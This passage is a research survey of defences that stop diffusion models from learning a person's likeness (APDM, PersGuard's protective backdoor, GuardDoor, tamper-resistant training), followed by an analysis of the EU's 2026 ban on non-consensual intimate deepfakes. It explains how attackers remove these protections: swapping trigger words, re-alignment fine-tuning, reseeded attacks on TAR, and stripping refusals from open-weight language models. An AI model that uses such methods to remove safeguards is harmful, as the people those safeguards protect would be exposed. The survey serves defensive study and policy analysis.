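### Simulating 20 steps of personalization

A model can resist the first step of fine-tuning and give way later. APDM therefore runs a short simulated attack before each protective update:

1. Copy the current model.
2. Train the copy for one step on the person's photos, using DreamBooth's loss.
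3. Work out how the copy's weights would have to change to lower the protective loss, and store that result.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the copy has taken 20 training steps.
5. Add up the 20 stored changes, apply a small move in that direction to the original model, and discard the copy.

The method repeats this 800 times, simulating 16,000 training steps in total. Each update accounts for 20 states the attacker's model might pass through, whereas IMMA simulates one step per round.

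Simulating more steps greatly reduced the similarity to the person, from 0.45 without the simulation to 0.34 with five steps, 0.21 with ten and 0.14 with 20. The score was still falling at 20 steps, so a longer simulation might protect better, but it would also take longer to run.

### How well APDM resists different attackers

The table gives DINO similarity to the person after an attacker has personalized the model. The main tests used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and DreamBooth. Custom Diffusion is a lighter method that trains only part of the cross-attention layers.

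| Attack | Unprotected model | APDM |
|---|---|---|
| Photos the defender used | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| 4 unseen photos | 0.69 | 0.16 |
| 12 unseen photos | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| Photos cloaked with Anti-DreamBooth | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| More varied captions for the generated pictures | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Custom Diffusion | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| A different rare word | 0.68 | 0.40 |

APDM's main advantage over cloaks is that it also works on unseen photos. In the same study, cloaks lost much of their effect when the attacker had even one clean photo. APDM seems to learn something about the person, not just particular pictures. Flipping or blurring the photos before training also made little difference to its protection.

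Its clearest weakness in these tests is that it depends on the choice of rare word. Protection uses only one such word, and an attacker who picked another got a similarity of 0.40. The protection was then only about half as effective as with the expected word. Choosing a different word takes no effort or skill, so designers of a defence should treat this as the normal case.

Protecting one person slightly weakened the model's general abilities. FID worsened from 25.98 to 28.85, and the score on GenEval, which checks whether pictures contain what the caption describes, fell from 0.430 to 0.402. Most users would probably accept total losses of this size, but these come from protecting only one person.

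### What a similarity of 0.14 means

DINO is not a face-recognition measure, and Lee and colleagues report neither identity scores nor face detection failure rates, so it is unclear how often the pictures contain a face or how closely those faces match the person.

APDM's DINO score is so low that it probably reflects broken pictures more than convincing pictures of somebody else. The defence in *PersGuard* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) makes a model draw Superman instead of the protected person. The resulting pictures still had a DINO similarity of 0.51 to 0.55 to that person, presumably because any two pictures of people have a lot in common. The two studies used different set-ups, but the gap is large. With APDM, BRISQUE, a measure of image quality on which higher is worse, also rose from 11 to 40. Lee and colleagues describe many of the pictures as full of artifacts.

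A damaged picture can still be recognisable, as the tests of cloaks showed. Lee and colleagues asked 25 people to compare pictures from APDM and three photo cloaks and choose the one in which the person was hardest to recognise. APDM received 86% of the votes. This is good evidence that APDM hides people better than those cloaks, but the participants only compared pictures, so the result doesn't show how often they could still recognise the person in the APDM pictures.

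### Whether the model can still learn other faces

People should still be able to personalize a protected model with their own photos. Lee and colleagues tested this with a cat, a sneaker and a pair of glasses. The average similarity was 0.63 with APDM and 0.60 without it, so the model could still learn these subjects.

Their appendices test more captions, training methods and protected objects, but they don't include fine-tuning the protected model on another person, which is the most important test of whether the protection is specific. The cat, the sneaker and the glasses are weaker tests because each has its own class noun and looks nothing like a face. APDM trains the model to favour a generic person over the protected one when the caption is "a photo of sks person", where "sks" is the rare word. Another user might give photos of their own family the same caption and find that the model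 resists learning them too.

If so, APDM would work partly by making the model bad at learning any face. The protected person would be no worse off, and some developers might prefer a model that can't learn faces at all. But such a model would be a much cruder product than one that blocks a single person on request.

### How hard the attacker tried

Lee and colleagues tested DreamBooth and Custom Diffusion but not LoRA, the method behind most of the celebrity models on Civitai. Results for full DreamBooth may not apply to LoRA. IMMA's protection, for example, varied considerably between the two.

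They also don't report how many steps the attacker trained for, which matters because the defence's lookahead is only 20 steps. It may still work well beyond that, since the 800 protective updates gradually move the model to weights from which learning is harder. But GIFT held for about 600 steps on Van Gogh's style and then weakened, so a single measurement can't show how long a protection lasts. A better test would report identity scores at regular intervals until the attacker's results stopped improving.

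### PersGuard's backdoor

PersGuard lowers the loss on the person's photos in advance, so that the attacker's training on them changes the model very little. IMMA and APDM are instead designed to keep that loss high, so that the attacker's training fails.

It uses a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Attackers usually plant backdoors to cause harm, but here the developer plants one to protect somebody. The training loss has three parts:

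L = L_backdoor + λ₁ L_class + λ₂ L_retain

L_backdoor makes the model produce a substitute when a caption contains the rare word, which can be a different subject, an empty scene or a picture with a warning mark. L_class keeps the model's output normal for captions without the rare word. L_retain is the ordinary personalization loss on the protected photos. Because the developer has already minimized it, the attacker's fine-tuning on those photos changes the weights only slightly, and the backdoor survives. Training on another person's photos starts from a higher loss and changes the weights more, which overwrites the backdoor.

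In their test on faces, Liu and colleagues protected five people from CelebA-HQ in one model, with Superman as the substitute. Similarity to the real person fell from 0.75–0.91 to 0.51–0.55, and similarity to the Superman pictures was at least 0.95 for all five. The model therefore generated clean pictures of someone else, which is better for the victim than a blotchy likeness.

PersGuard also includes a version of the test that APDM lacks, using unprotected subjects from the same class as the protected one. Their DINO similarity was 0.78, compared with 0.74 for a normal model. The experiment mainly used animals and objects, though. For unprotected people, Liu and colleagues show example pictures.

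The protection depends heavily on what the developer can predict. The table shows DINO similarity to the protected subject for standard PersGuard and for a version trained with varied rare words, class names and captions. In a related test, pictures from an unprotected model scored 0.83.

| Attacker | Standard PersGuard | Varied training |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the expected photos, word and caption | 0.24 | 0.37 |
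| Uses an unexpected word, class name and caption | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Uses photos the developer has never seen | 0.88 | 0.56 |

Standard PersGuard gave almost no protection when the attacker had new photos, which is a serious problem for anyone whom other people can photograph. The varied version kept a useful part of its effect, perhaps because the developer had trained it with words like "animal" and "pet", which are close in meaning to the attacker's word, "puppy".

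PersGuard worked well against LoRA, reducing similarity from 0.82 to 0.37, but much less well against Textual Inversion, where similarity fell only from 0.79 to 0.66. Textual Inversion can partly bypass the trigger because it doesn't change the network's weights.

In all these tests, the attacker trained for only 50 steps, which Liu and colleagues say avoids overfitting. A short run favours a defence that relies on the weights changing very little. An attacker who asks for a picture of their ex-partner and gets a substitute such as Superman will also know at once that something is wrong, and has good reason to train for longer or try another model.

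### The cost per protected person

APDM takes about nine hours to protect one subject on a single professional graphics card. At that rate, protecting a thousand people would take one card about a year. IMMA is much faster, taking six minutes per object in its LoRA test. The photo cloak PDM takes about a second per photo.

A large developer could provide nine GPU hours for each request. Combining the protections in one model is harder. Lee and colleagues designed APDM for a single subject, and they leave it to future work to protect several people together or add someone to an already protected model. Each addition could weaken the earlier protections or further reduce the model's quality. If each person raised FID by as much as the first did, protecting ten people would raise it from 26 to about 55. The actual increase might be smaller or larger, and finding out would require a test.

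Evidence from the other methods is limited. MIMA handled three subjects, and PersGuard handled five faces with full scores for each. Liu and colleagues also tried larger groups. Protection stayed stable when the subjects came from different categories but declined mildly when they shared a category, as faces do, because similar subjects compete for the same parts of the model.

The developer would also have to repeat the work for each model it released, and only the next version would protect a person who asked after a release. Each request would also need an identity check, since otherwise anyone could block a model from learning somebody else's face. Liu and colleagues recommend verified requests and public rules on how developers use such backdoors.

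### An independent test of immunization

Developers of a defence choose the attacks they test it against. In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when the real attacker differs from the one the defender simulated. They tested IMMA, MIMA and two later methods, CLAMP, which is supposed to withstand thousands of fine-tuning steps, and CondNum, which protects image classifiers. The image-generation tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the styles of five artists.

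Li and colleagues varied the attacker's training data, the fine-tuning settings or the model's starting weights, one at a time. These changes substantially weakened the protection. In many cases, the immunized model relearned the blocked content nearly as well as an ordinary model, and in some cases at least as quickly. The researchers conclude that these methods overfit to the attack they were trained against and can give developers a false sense of security.

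An attacker's training pictures will usually differ from the defender's, because attackers normally collect their own. IMMA's relearning tests used separate pictures for the defender and the attacker, but the same version of Stable Diffusion generated both sets, so they may have been more alike than a developer's pictures and a stranger's would be.

Li and colleagues did not test faces or include APDM, GIFT or PersGuard. APDM's tests with unseen photos suggest that it works better on new data, at least when the rest of the attack matches the simulation. Its weaker result with a different rare word suggests the same kind of dependence that Li and colleagues found in IMMA and MIMA.

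## Whether protection in the weights survives deliberate removal

IMMA and APDM train a model to resist learning a subject. A developer can also train a model to spoil pictures that carry a particular mark and treat all others normally. The mark then only has to trigger the model's response, so it can be much fainter than a cloak that does the damage itself. But part of the protection is now in the weights, and anyone who downloads them can try to remove it with further training.

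### Training a model to spoil marked pictures

Zeng, Cao and Lin (2025), in *GuardDoor*, proposed an early version of this idea to prevent editing. To mark a photo, the provider passes it once through an ordinary copy of Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, which leaves faint, fine-grained noise that differs from picture to picture. The provider then fine-tunes the encoder half of the model's autoencoder with the loss

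L = ‖D(E(x)) − x‖² + α ‖E(x_marked) − E(x_black)‖²

E is the encoder, D is the unchanged decoder and α is a weight. The first term trains E so that D reproduces ordinary pictures. The second trains E to give a marked picture the same encoding as a black image, so an editing model receives no information about the picture's content.

Zeng and colleagues tested this on 400 pictures, half celebrity faces and half paintings, and had GPT-4o rate the protection from 0 to 10. GuardDoor scored 10.0 on unprocessed pictures, 9.0 after the purifier DiffPure, and 7.2 after IMPRESS, a purifier made to remove cloaks. PhotoGuard scored 5.6, 4.5 and 4.1. GuardDoor did less well on faces from a collection it wasn't trained on, where IMPRESS lowered its score from 9.9 to 6.3. The model might also spoil harmless edits of pictures made with Stable Diffusion, because those pictures have already passed through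 the same autoencoder.

All of these attacks process the picture and leave the model alone.

### Four requirements for a protected release

Kang, Park and Ahn (2026), in *Beyond User-Side Defenses*, examined what happens when the attacker changes the model instead. They argue that a protected open model has to meet four requirements. It has to prevent the actual misuse, such as editing or personalization, because a change in the model's inner workings may not affect the final picture (effectiveness). It has to handle ordinary pictures as the original model did (fidelity). It should respond to the cloaks people already use, so nobody has to mark their old photos again (compatibility). Finally, its protection has to keep working after somebody tries to train it out (tamper resistance). Researchers can judge tamper resistance only against a stated type of attack and amount of computing.

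GuardDoor doesn't meet the compatibility requirement, because it responds to the provider's own mark. Kang and colleagues use the existing cloak Mist with a budget of 2 out of 255, far below the 12 or 13 common for face cloaks. They train the encoder and much of the decoder so that a cloaked picture comes out as a high-contrast pattern showing the picture's identifier.

Kang and colleagues describe an attack they call re-alignment, in which someone with the published weights and the public cloaking tool fine-tunes the model until cloaked pictures come out normally again. Purification has to process every photo, but the attacker has to re-align the model only once and can then use it on any number of cloaked photos.

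### Simulating more of the attack

To resist re-alignment, the developer trains the model against a simulated version of it:

L = L_keep(θ) + λ L_after(ψ)

Here θ is the weights the developer will publish, and ψ is what those weights become after the simulated attack. L_keep preserves the model's behaviour before any attack. L_after does three things at the attacked weights. It rewards the model for still producing the pattern from cloaked pictures, it keeps ordinary pictures normal, and it adds a penalty when a cloaked picture starts to come out close to the original:

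max(0, m − ‖D(E(x_cloaked)) − x‖²)

The penalty is zero as long as the squared difference stays above the margin m.

The simplest simulated attack takes three to five fine-tuning steps from the current weights. Kang and colleagues found that three simulated steps moved the weights only 2% as far as a real attack did in ten passes through its training pictures, and five steps moved them 4% as far. The directions of the simulated and real changes also diverged as the real attack continued, with their cosine similarity falling from 0.25 after two passes to 0.17 after ten and 0.05 after 50. Training on such a short simulation protects the model only at weights very near the starting point, and a real attack moves beyond them almost immediately.

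Once per round of training, the longer version also runs a simulated attack through the whole training set and records how far each weight moved, Δ. The short simulation then starts from θ + Δ instead of θ, so the developer tests the protection at weights that an attacker would reach much later. Treating Δ as a fixed shift avoids tracing the effect of every step in the long attack. The longer simulation moved the weights 59% as far as ten passes of the real attack. Its direction also stayed closer to the real attack's, with a similarity of 0.20 after ten passes and 0.10 after 50. These similarities are low, but two random directions among the encoder's 34 million weights would have a similarity of about 0.0002.

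### How much protection remained

Kang and colleagues trained their models on 3,602 paintings, ran the attack on 73 others by Monet, and measured protection on 100 more. For each test picture, they edited the cloaked and uncloaked versions the same way and compared the results using LPIPS, where a higher score means the two edited pictures look less alike. Stable Diffusion 2.1 without protective training scores 0.225, so they count the protection as removed at or below that score. They measured fidelity by comparing how the protected and original autoencoders reproduce uncloaked pictures.

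| Model | Before the attack | After 1 pass | After 20 passes | Fidelity before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protective training only | 0.751 | 0.121 | 0.118 | 30.9 dB |
| With short simulation | 0.764 | below 0.225 | 0.107 | 29.8 dB |
| With long simulation | 0.743 | 0.714 | 0.622 | 25.7 dB |
| With long simulation, second run | 0.734 | – | 0.495 | 26.3 dB |

Without the long simulation, a single pass removed everything the developer had added, and the scores even fell well below 0.225. Kang and colleagues suspect that the attack also cancelled the cloak's own effect, though they didn't test this. If so, the attacker's model handles cloaked pictures better than an ordinary model does.

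The long simulation made a large difference. Measured from the 0.225 baseline, the first run kept 77% of its added protection after 20 passes and the second kept 53%. After 50 passes, the second run scored 0.424 and still had 39% of its added protection. The two runs used identical settings, so much of the variation between them comes from chance.

This resistance lowers image fidelity for every user of the model. The drop from 30.9 to 25.7 dB means that the squared difference from the original autoencoder's output is about 3.3 times as large. The loss is smaller when measured against the pictures themselves, because the original autoencoder also makes errors. It scores 27.2 dB and the hardened model 24.7 dB, so the squared error is about 1.8 times as large. Leaving out the penalty for coming close to the original picture improved fidelity by only 0.3 dB, but lowered the score after 20 passes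 to 0.161.

The attack also lowered the fidelity of the attacker's copy from 25.7 to 21.3 dB. Someone using this attack might therefore have to accept a less convincing picture.

### Untested attacks and untested faces

No attack in the study was tailored to the new defence. The attacker used one fixed set of training settings and changed only the encoder, although the developer had also changed parts of the decoder. The attack made at most 1,460 updates to the weights, in twenty passes through 73 paintings, whereas the hardening took 36 hours on a high-end consumer graphics card. Kang and colleagues call their result "a delay on a single consumer GPU, not security", and advise people not to rely on it when deciding what to publish.

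The experiment used paintings, so it has no identity scores, and GuardDoor's weaker results on unfamiliar faces suggest that the findings might not hold for faces. The experiment also tested editing, not personalization. DreamBooth and LoRA training on Stable Diffusion pass each photo through the encoder too, so a model that turns cloaked photos into patterns should learn the patterns instead of the face, but this needs testing.

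The protection score measures only how different two edits are, so it doesn't distinguish a working protection from a badly damaged picture. Beyond 20 passes, the hardened model no longer produced its pattern, and the edits broke up into texture. Heavy texture still spoils a painting, but a face can remain recognisable under it. For one of the 100 test pictures, the hardened model gave no protection even before the attack.

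The design also works only if the photo still carries the cloak. If a purifier removes it, the model has nothing to respond to, and Kang and colleagues list this as an open question. Uncloaked photos are unprotected by design, because the fidelity requirement means the model must treat them normally. APDM has an advantage here because it also works on photos the developer has never seen.

### TAR and its later tests

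The idea of training against a simulated attack has a longer record in language models. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced TAR, which is meant to keep a model from relearning hazardous knowledge. (*Patronus* (2025) applies similar training to image models, but against unsafe content and not particular people.) TAR first suppresses the knowledge with an ordinary unlearning method. It then minimizes

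λ₁ E[L_resist(attack(θ))] + λ₂ L_retain(θ)

The first term measures how well the model resists after an attack has changed its weights, averaged over many simulated attacks of 64 steps each. The second term preserves the model's other abilities.

Protection depended critically on the choice of L_resist. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to raise the attacker's loss, that loss rose sharply for the first few steps, but the attacker then recovered. When they instead rewarded uncertainty, so that the model spread its predictions over many possible next words, protection lasted throughout the simulated attack. With Kang and colleagues' short simulation, protection also lasted only for the start of the attack.

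TAR's first results were impressive. On a multiple-choice test related to biological weapons, where guessing scores 25%, the undefended model scored 70.5% and the TAR model 28.1%. After fine-tuning attacks, mostly of 500 steps, the TAR model averaged 35.2%, while models protected by four other methods recovered to between 61% and 66%. TAR also lowered scores on ordinary knowledge by an average of 10.6 percentage points across three hazardous fields. Tamirisa and colleagues noted that its resistance to lighter kinds of fine-tuning, the family that includes LoRA, varied.

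Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, then repeated three of TAR's own attacks five times each, changing only the random seed. Two of the three had failed completely in the original evaluation, but the best attempt with each attack now scored above 60%. An attacker would keep that attempt and discard the rest. The researchers also found damage that the first study had missed. Accuracy on school-level maths problems had fallen from 74.4% to 4.8%, and the model often gave garbled answers to harmless biology questions.

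Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) developed a more standardized test, *TamperBench*, which focused on whether language models still refuse harmful requests after an attack. They ran nine kinds of attack on 21 models, trying 40 configurations of each attack on each model. The version of TAR designed to preserve refusals lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the defended model scored about 0.18 on a general knowledge test, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. No defence tested withstood full-strength attacks.

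In their review of the field, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report that independent testers have confirmed resistance to at most several hundred steps of fine-tuning, although developers often report thousands or more. They note that even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. They are unsure whether a shortage of training data could hold attackers back, but it can't with faces, because the attacker needs only a few photos.

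The number of steps can itself mislead. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of a language model, one of which had never seen certain hazardous texts. That version learned the material more slowly, reaching 58.5% accuracy on the attacker's training questions while the other reached 68.9%. But a change that took little compute, altering how the unexposed version's weights represented the same behaviour, raised its accuracy to 69.3%. They also prove that removing information can't by itself guarantee slow relearning.

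Qi and colleagues suggest describing tamper resistance the way certifiers describe safes. One common rating means a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of tools for 15 minutes. Described this way, Kang and colleagues' protection withstands 20 passes of one removal method.

### The unprotected models people already have

Kang and colleagues assume that the attacker can't get unprotected weights for the parts the provider has changed. Otherwise, the attacker could put the original parts back without any training. Their experiment doesn't meet this assumption, since the original Stable Diffusion 2.1 is public, but they use that model as a stand-in for a future one that its developer releases only in protected form.

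A developer could meet this condition with a new model by never publishing an unprotected version, even as an early preview, and by not building the protected parts from components that are already public. The protection would still end if one unprotected copy leaked.

This condition doesn't cover an attacker who uses a different unprotected model that can depict the person well enough. Tamirisa and colleagues exclude attackers who could afford to train their own model from scratch, but attackers who want pictures of faces don't need to, because developers have been giving capable models away since 2022. Casper and colleagues note that a company can withdraw a model it hosts, but nobody can reliably stop people from using and sharing copies of an open one. They also report that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

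A protected release can still help in some cases, because many people, apps and websites use open models without changing them. Qi and colleagues consider a safeguard useful even if it survives only harmless fine-tuning, since it stops users from removing the protection by accident.

Deliberate removal is harder to contain because only one person has to do it. According to Casper and colleagues, thousands of language models with their safeguards trained away are already in circulation. If somebody trained away an image model's protection and uploaded the result, anyone else could download the unprotected model.

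### How far ahead a protected model would have to be

Suppose Q_new is how useful the new model would be to an attacker without its protection, and Q_old is how useful the best unprotected model is. C is the cost of removing the protection, measured on the same scale. The attacker will either use the old model or pay to strip the new one, so the protection reduces what they can achieve by

Q_new − max(Q_old, Q_new − C) = min(Q_new − Q_old, C)

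This assumes that the new model is better than the old one. The benefit of protection is the quality gap between them or the burden of removal, whichever is smaller. With invented quality scores of 70 for the new model and 60 for the old one, a protection that nobody can remove has a benefit of only 10. If the burden of removal is 3, the benefit is 3.

For still pictures of faces, both numbers now look small. The quality gap between generations can be large, as Park and colleagues showed with SDXL and Stable Diffusion 1.5. But SDXL is unprotected and public. It came out in 2023 and is still widely used, so many people evidently find an older model good enough. And once a picture is a convincing likeness, a better model can add little.

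The gap would matter more if new models could do something older ones can't, such as making several minutes of consistent full-body video from one poor photo. It would also grow if viewers or detection software could spot older models' output, which would make those models less useful for fraud or disinformation, though not for sexual deepfakes.

Any such gap lasts only until somebody releases an unprotected model of similar quality. Casper and colleagues estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months. If an unprotected model followed a protected one after a similar delay, the protection would matter for a year at most. Developers would have to coordinate to keep the gap open longer.

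The best argument for starting now is that unprotected releases permanently raise Q_old, the quality of the best unprotected model. If all developers protected their models from now on, Q_old would stay at today's level while new models improved, and the protection would become more valuable every year. But it would have to withstand years of attacks by people with better tools, because nobody can update the copies already downloaded.

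## The EU ban of December 2026 and what it asks of model providers

Protecting every new open model would require developers to coordinate, and legislation is one way to achieve that. Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent. The ban covers sexual images, not likeness in general, so a fake video of a politician giving a speech falls outside it.

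The European Commission's original proposal did not include the ban. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the European Parliament each added a version of it in March 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

### Whom the ban binds

The ban is part of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act. It applies to realistic images, video and audio that show a person's intimate parts or show the person in sexually explicit activity. Consent must be explicit and cover the generation itself, so permission to use an ordinary photo isn't enough. The face or body must look credible but doesn't have to match the person's real appearance exactly. The ban doesn't cover cartoons or partly nude pictures in which no intimate parts are visible. A parallel ban covers child sexual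 abuse material.

The AI Act distinguishes providers, who put an AI system on the EU market or into service, from deployers, who use one. The adopted wording, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, binds a provider in two cases:

1. The system's intended purpose is to make the banned material, as with a "nudification" app that undresses people in photos.
2. The system's design, training or capabilities make such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without "significant technical modification", and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

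General-purpose image models come under the second case, if they come under the ban at all.

A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material, so accidental results don't count. Alexandersson (2026) writes in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa* that the ban also binds private individuals. That is doubtful, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for a personal, non-professional activity, and the 2026 amendments did not change the definition. Someone who makes a sexual deepfake of an acquaintance at home may therefore face more legal risk from criminal law, which still applies, than from the ban.

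The maximum fine is the higher of €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). For small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups, the maximum is the lower of the two. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €700 million, while a start-up with a turnover of €2 million could face no more than €140,000. Some developers of open image models and many makers of undressing apps are small companies.

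The Commission has not yet issued final guidance on the new bans. Its 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices don't cover them, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the Commission opened a consultation on draft guidelines for the bans on 2 December, which runs until 8 January 2027. For now, the main official explanation is in the regulation's recitals, which come before the articles and give the legislators' reasons. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but recitals create no duties by themselves.

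### Whether a developer answers for other people's fine-tuning

The wording does not settle whether a developer of open weights is responsible for what other people train into the model, but several points suggest that the developer could be. The second case depends on what a system can do, so good intentions are no defence. Misuse by fine-tuning is also clearly foreseeable, because people have shared tens of thousands of likeness models since 2022. Alexandersson notes that the AI Act's usual exemption for open-source software doesn't apply to prohibited practices. The recitals also treat open-source release as a factor in deciding which corrective measures are reasonable after misuse.

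The ban, however, applies to AI systems, and the AI Act treats a model as one component of a system. Alexandersson considers it uncertain whether the ban covers distributing weights alone. On this reading, someone who fine-tunes an open model or makes a LoRA to undress people would be a provider in their own right, and responsibility for the harmful ability they added would lie with them.

The phrase "significant technical modification" may matter even more, and the articles don't define it. Different kinds of misuse need very different amounts of change to the model:

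| What the user does | Change to the model | Likely position of the original developer |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a celebrity the model already knows | None | Responsible, if the release counts as a system |
| Supplies one photo to a model that accepts reference photos | None | Responsible, if the release counts as a system |
| Deletes a separate safety filter | Very small | Probably responsible, on the same condition |
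| Trains a LoRA on a few photos of a person | A small add-on, often trained in minutes | Disputed |
| Retrains the model on a large collection of sexual images | Large | Probably not responsible |

It is hard to say whether LoRA training counts as a significant modification. It changes how the model behaves, which suggests that it does. But it needs little skill, and a regulator could argue that a change thousands of people make at home with ready-made software isn't significant. Under the recitals, providers should consider foreseeable ways around their safeguards that don't involve significant modification, which leaves the same question open.

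The ban seems to apply most clearly to zero-shot tools and least clearly to DreamBooth and LoRA. Zero-shot tools also seem to be the main risk to private people. On this reading, a developer can't rely on a filter that users can delete.

### Whether blocking a person could count as a safeguard

The recitals' examples of suitable safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, checking prompts and generated images, restricting use, detecting abuse, and acting on reports. Blocking a named person is not among them, but the list is open-ended, so a provider could still argue that identity unlearning or immunization should count.

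The argument would be weak if that were the provider's only safeguard. The second case concerns intimate images of any identifiable person, and these methods protect only people the developer has handled individually. APDM needs nine GPU hours per person, so covering the EU's roughly 450 million residents would keep about 460,000 GPUs busy for a year, even if somebody found a way to combine the results in one model. A provider can satisfy the ban with far fewer resources by making the model bad at generating nudity, because the banned picture needs both a recognisable person and sexual content.

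Providers also have to correct misuse that they observe or that is reported to them, and unlearning fits this duty better. If the provider of a hosted portrait service learned that users were making intimate pictures of one woman, it could tighten its filters and also use a method such as PIU or IREU to remove her from the model. With an open model, this correction would apply only to the next version.

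According to the recitals, a safeguard is adequate if it matches the state of the art and demonstrably prevents the banned material or sufficiently reduces its likelihood. That would be hard to show for most methods designed to block a person's likeness, because they are rarely tested on sexual images and many are judged by average similarity scores. The law asks whether the person is identifiable, and some pictures can still be recognisable when the average score is good.

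Cloaks fit the ban even less well, because the person in the photo applies them, but the ban puts the duty on the provider. A provider could train its model to respond to cloaked photos, as Kang and colleagues did, but the model would still accept any uncloaked photo.

### Checks in hosted services

A company that runs the model on its own servers can apply most of the measures in the recitals. It can refuse requests to undress somebody, scan finished pictures for nudity, and suspend accounts after repeated attempts. Filters make mistakes, so a user who can keep trying will probably get a picture through, but abuse detection can stop that user after the first ten attempts.

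Under the recitals, services intended for intimate images should also collect the depicted person's consent reliably and be able to demonstrate it. A checkbox would hardly meet that standard, because it shows only what the uploader claims. A service could ask for a live selfie and compare it with the uploaded photo, which would at least show that the user and the person in the photo look alike. This check has the weaknesses of face recognition, including the need to choose a similarity cutoff, and it can't show whether somebody agreed under pressure.

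Many tools had no such checks when legislators adopted the ban. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a European watchdog's test in which seven of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face undressed a woman in response to a plain prompt. It also reports that only 3% had any moderation, a figure that must refer to a larger group than those nine. The test shows how often providers had left out safeguards, which the ban could change, but not how well checks on photos or consent work once installed.

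None of these checks reaches someone working offline, who controls the software.

### Removing models from sharing sites

The first case of the ban probably covers a person who publishes a LoRA for making sexual pictures of a named woman, if a regulator accepts that the add-on is a system or part of one. The ban applies less directly to the site that hosts the file, because the site didn't make the LoRA and its duties come mainly from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

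The sites' own rules have had a larger effect so far, above all Civitai's mass deletion in 2025, though users re-uploaded some of those models elsewhere. Removal makes a ready-made likeness harder to find, which may stop a casual user. But people who have already downloaded the file keep it, and a few photos are enough to train a new one. Removal also doesn't help a private person whose likeness nobody has uploaded as a model.

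Early enforcement has focused on other companies. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission is questioning Google, Apple and Meta about how undressing apps reach people through their platforms. *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites were still available in the EU a day after the ban began. That is too soon to judge the law, but it shows that these sites had not withdrawn in advance.

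Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Targeted and Ignored* that pressure on large platforms misses much of the problem, because most of the harm occurs on small sites, often outside the EU. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them, including 46 women, to deepfake pornography. This broad count includes search results for pages that are no longer online. Eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online. Pages about 22 members also placed a link to an undressing app beside the member's biography or portrait.

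Their proposals include duties for app stores, payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars. These duties could make undressing services harder to run as businesses, but they would have little effect on someone who already has an open model and uses it without paying anyone.

### Keeping sexual images out of the training data

The recitals list data cleaning first, and of these measures it is the most likely to affect someone who runs the model offline. If the developer removes sexual images before training, the published weights contain less of the knowledge an attacker needs, and this protection doesn't depend on a separate filter that the attacker could delete.

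Attempts to keep faces out of an image model fail because a useful model needs general knowledge of people, but it can do without detailed knowledge of sexual activity. If the model lacks that knowledge, an attacker would have to teach it a whole category of pictures, which probably takes more material and training than teaching it one face.

Filtering can still damage ordinary uses. Stability AI filtered adult images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0 in 2022, but the filter also removed many harmless pictures of people, so the company loosened it for version 2.1. DreamBooth still learned faces well on version 2.1. This kind of filtering limits what a model can show a person doing, but it doesn't stop the model from learning the person's likeness.

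The protection also lasts only until someone trains the model on the missing content. Sexual images are easy to collect in large numbers, and one person can share an add-on trained on them with everyone. Rosati and colleagues' results for language models suggest that an attacker might find an easy way to speed up the relearning. Older models trained on unfiltered data also remain available.

### The dispute over "reasonable and adequate"

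The law sets no required failure rate, lists no compulsory measures and doesn't define a significant modification, so developers can't be sure in advance whether a release is legal. The article calls for safeguards that "reliably prevent" the banned material, while the recitals also accept measures that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. Because fines can reach 7% of turnover, this uncertainty could discourage harmless releases or lead companies to add filters that look good in an audit but do little to prevent the banned material.

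Critics have raised parts of this objection. Alexandersson, writing for a Swedish digital-rights group, questions how the ban applies to open models, weights and add-ons. *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026), written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch before the text was final, welcomed the planned ban but warned that careless drafting could prohibit legitimate uses. Shultz and colleagues are more worried about gaps and want the rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models.

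The European Parliament and Council argue that the flexible wording keeps the ban proportionate, and in the recitals they describe the restrictions as "closely tailored". The restrictions apply only to realistic depictions of identifiable people without their consent, and general-purpose tools need only reasonable and adequate safeguards. What is reasonable depends on the system, so a website operator who receives every request can have heavier duties than a developer who publishes weights and has no contact with users. A standard tied to the state of the art also becomes stricter as methods improve, whereas a fixed technical rule would quickly go out of date.

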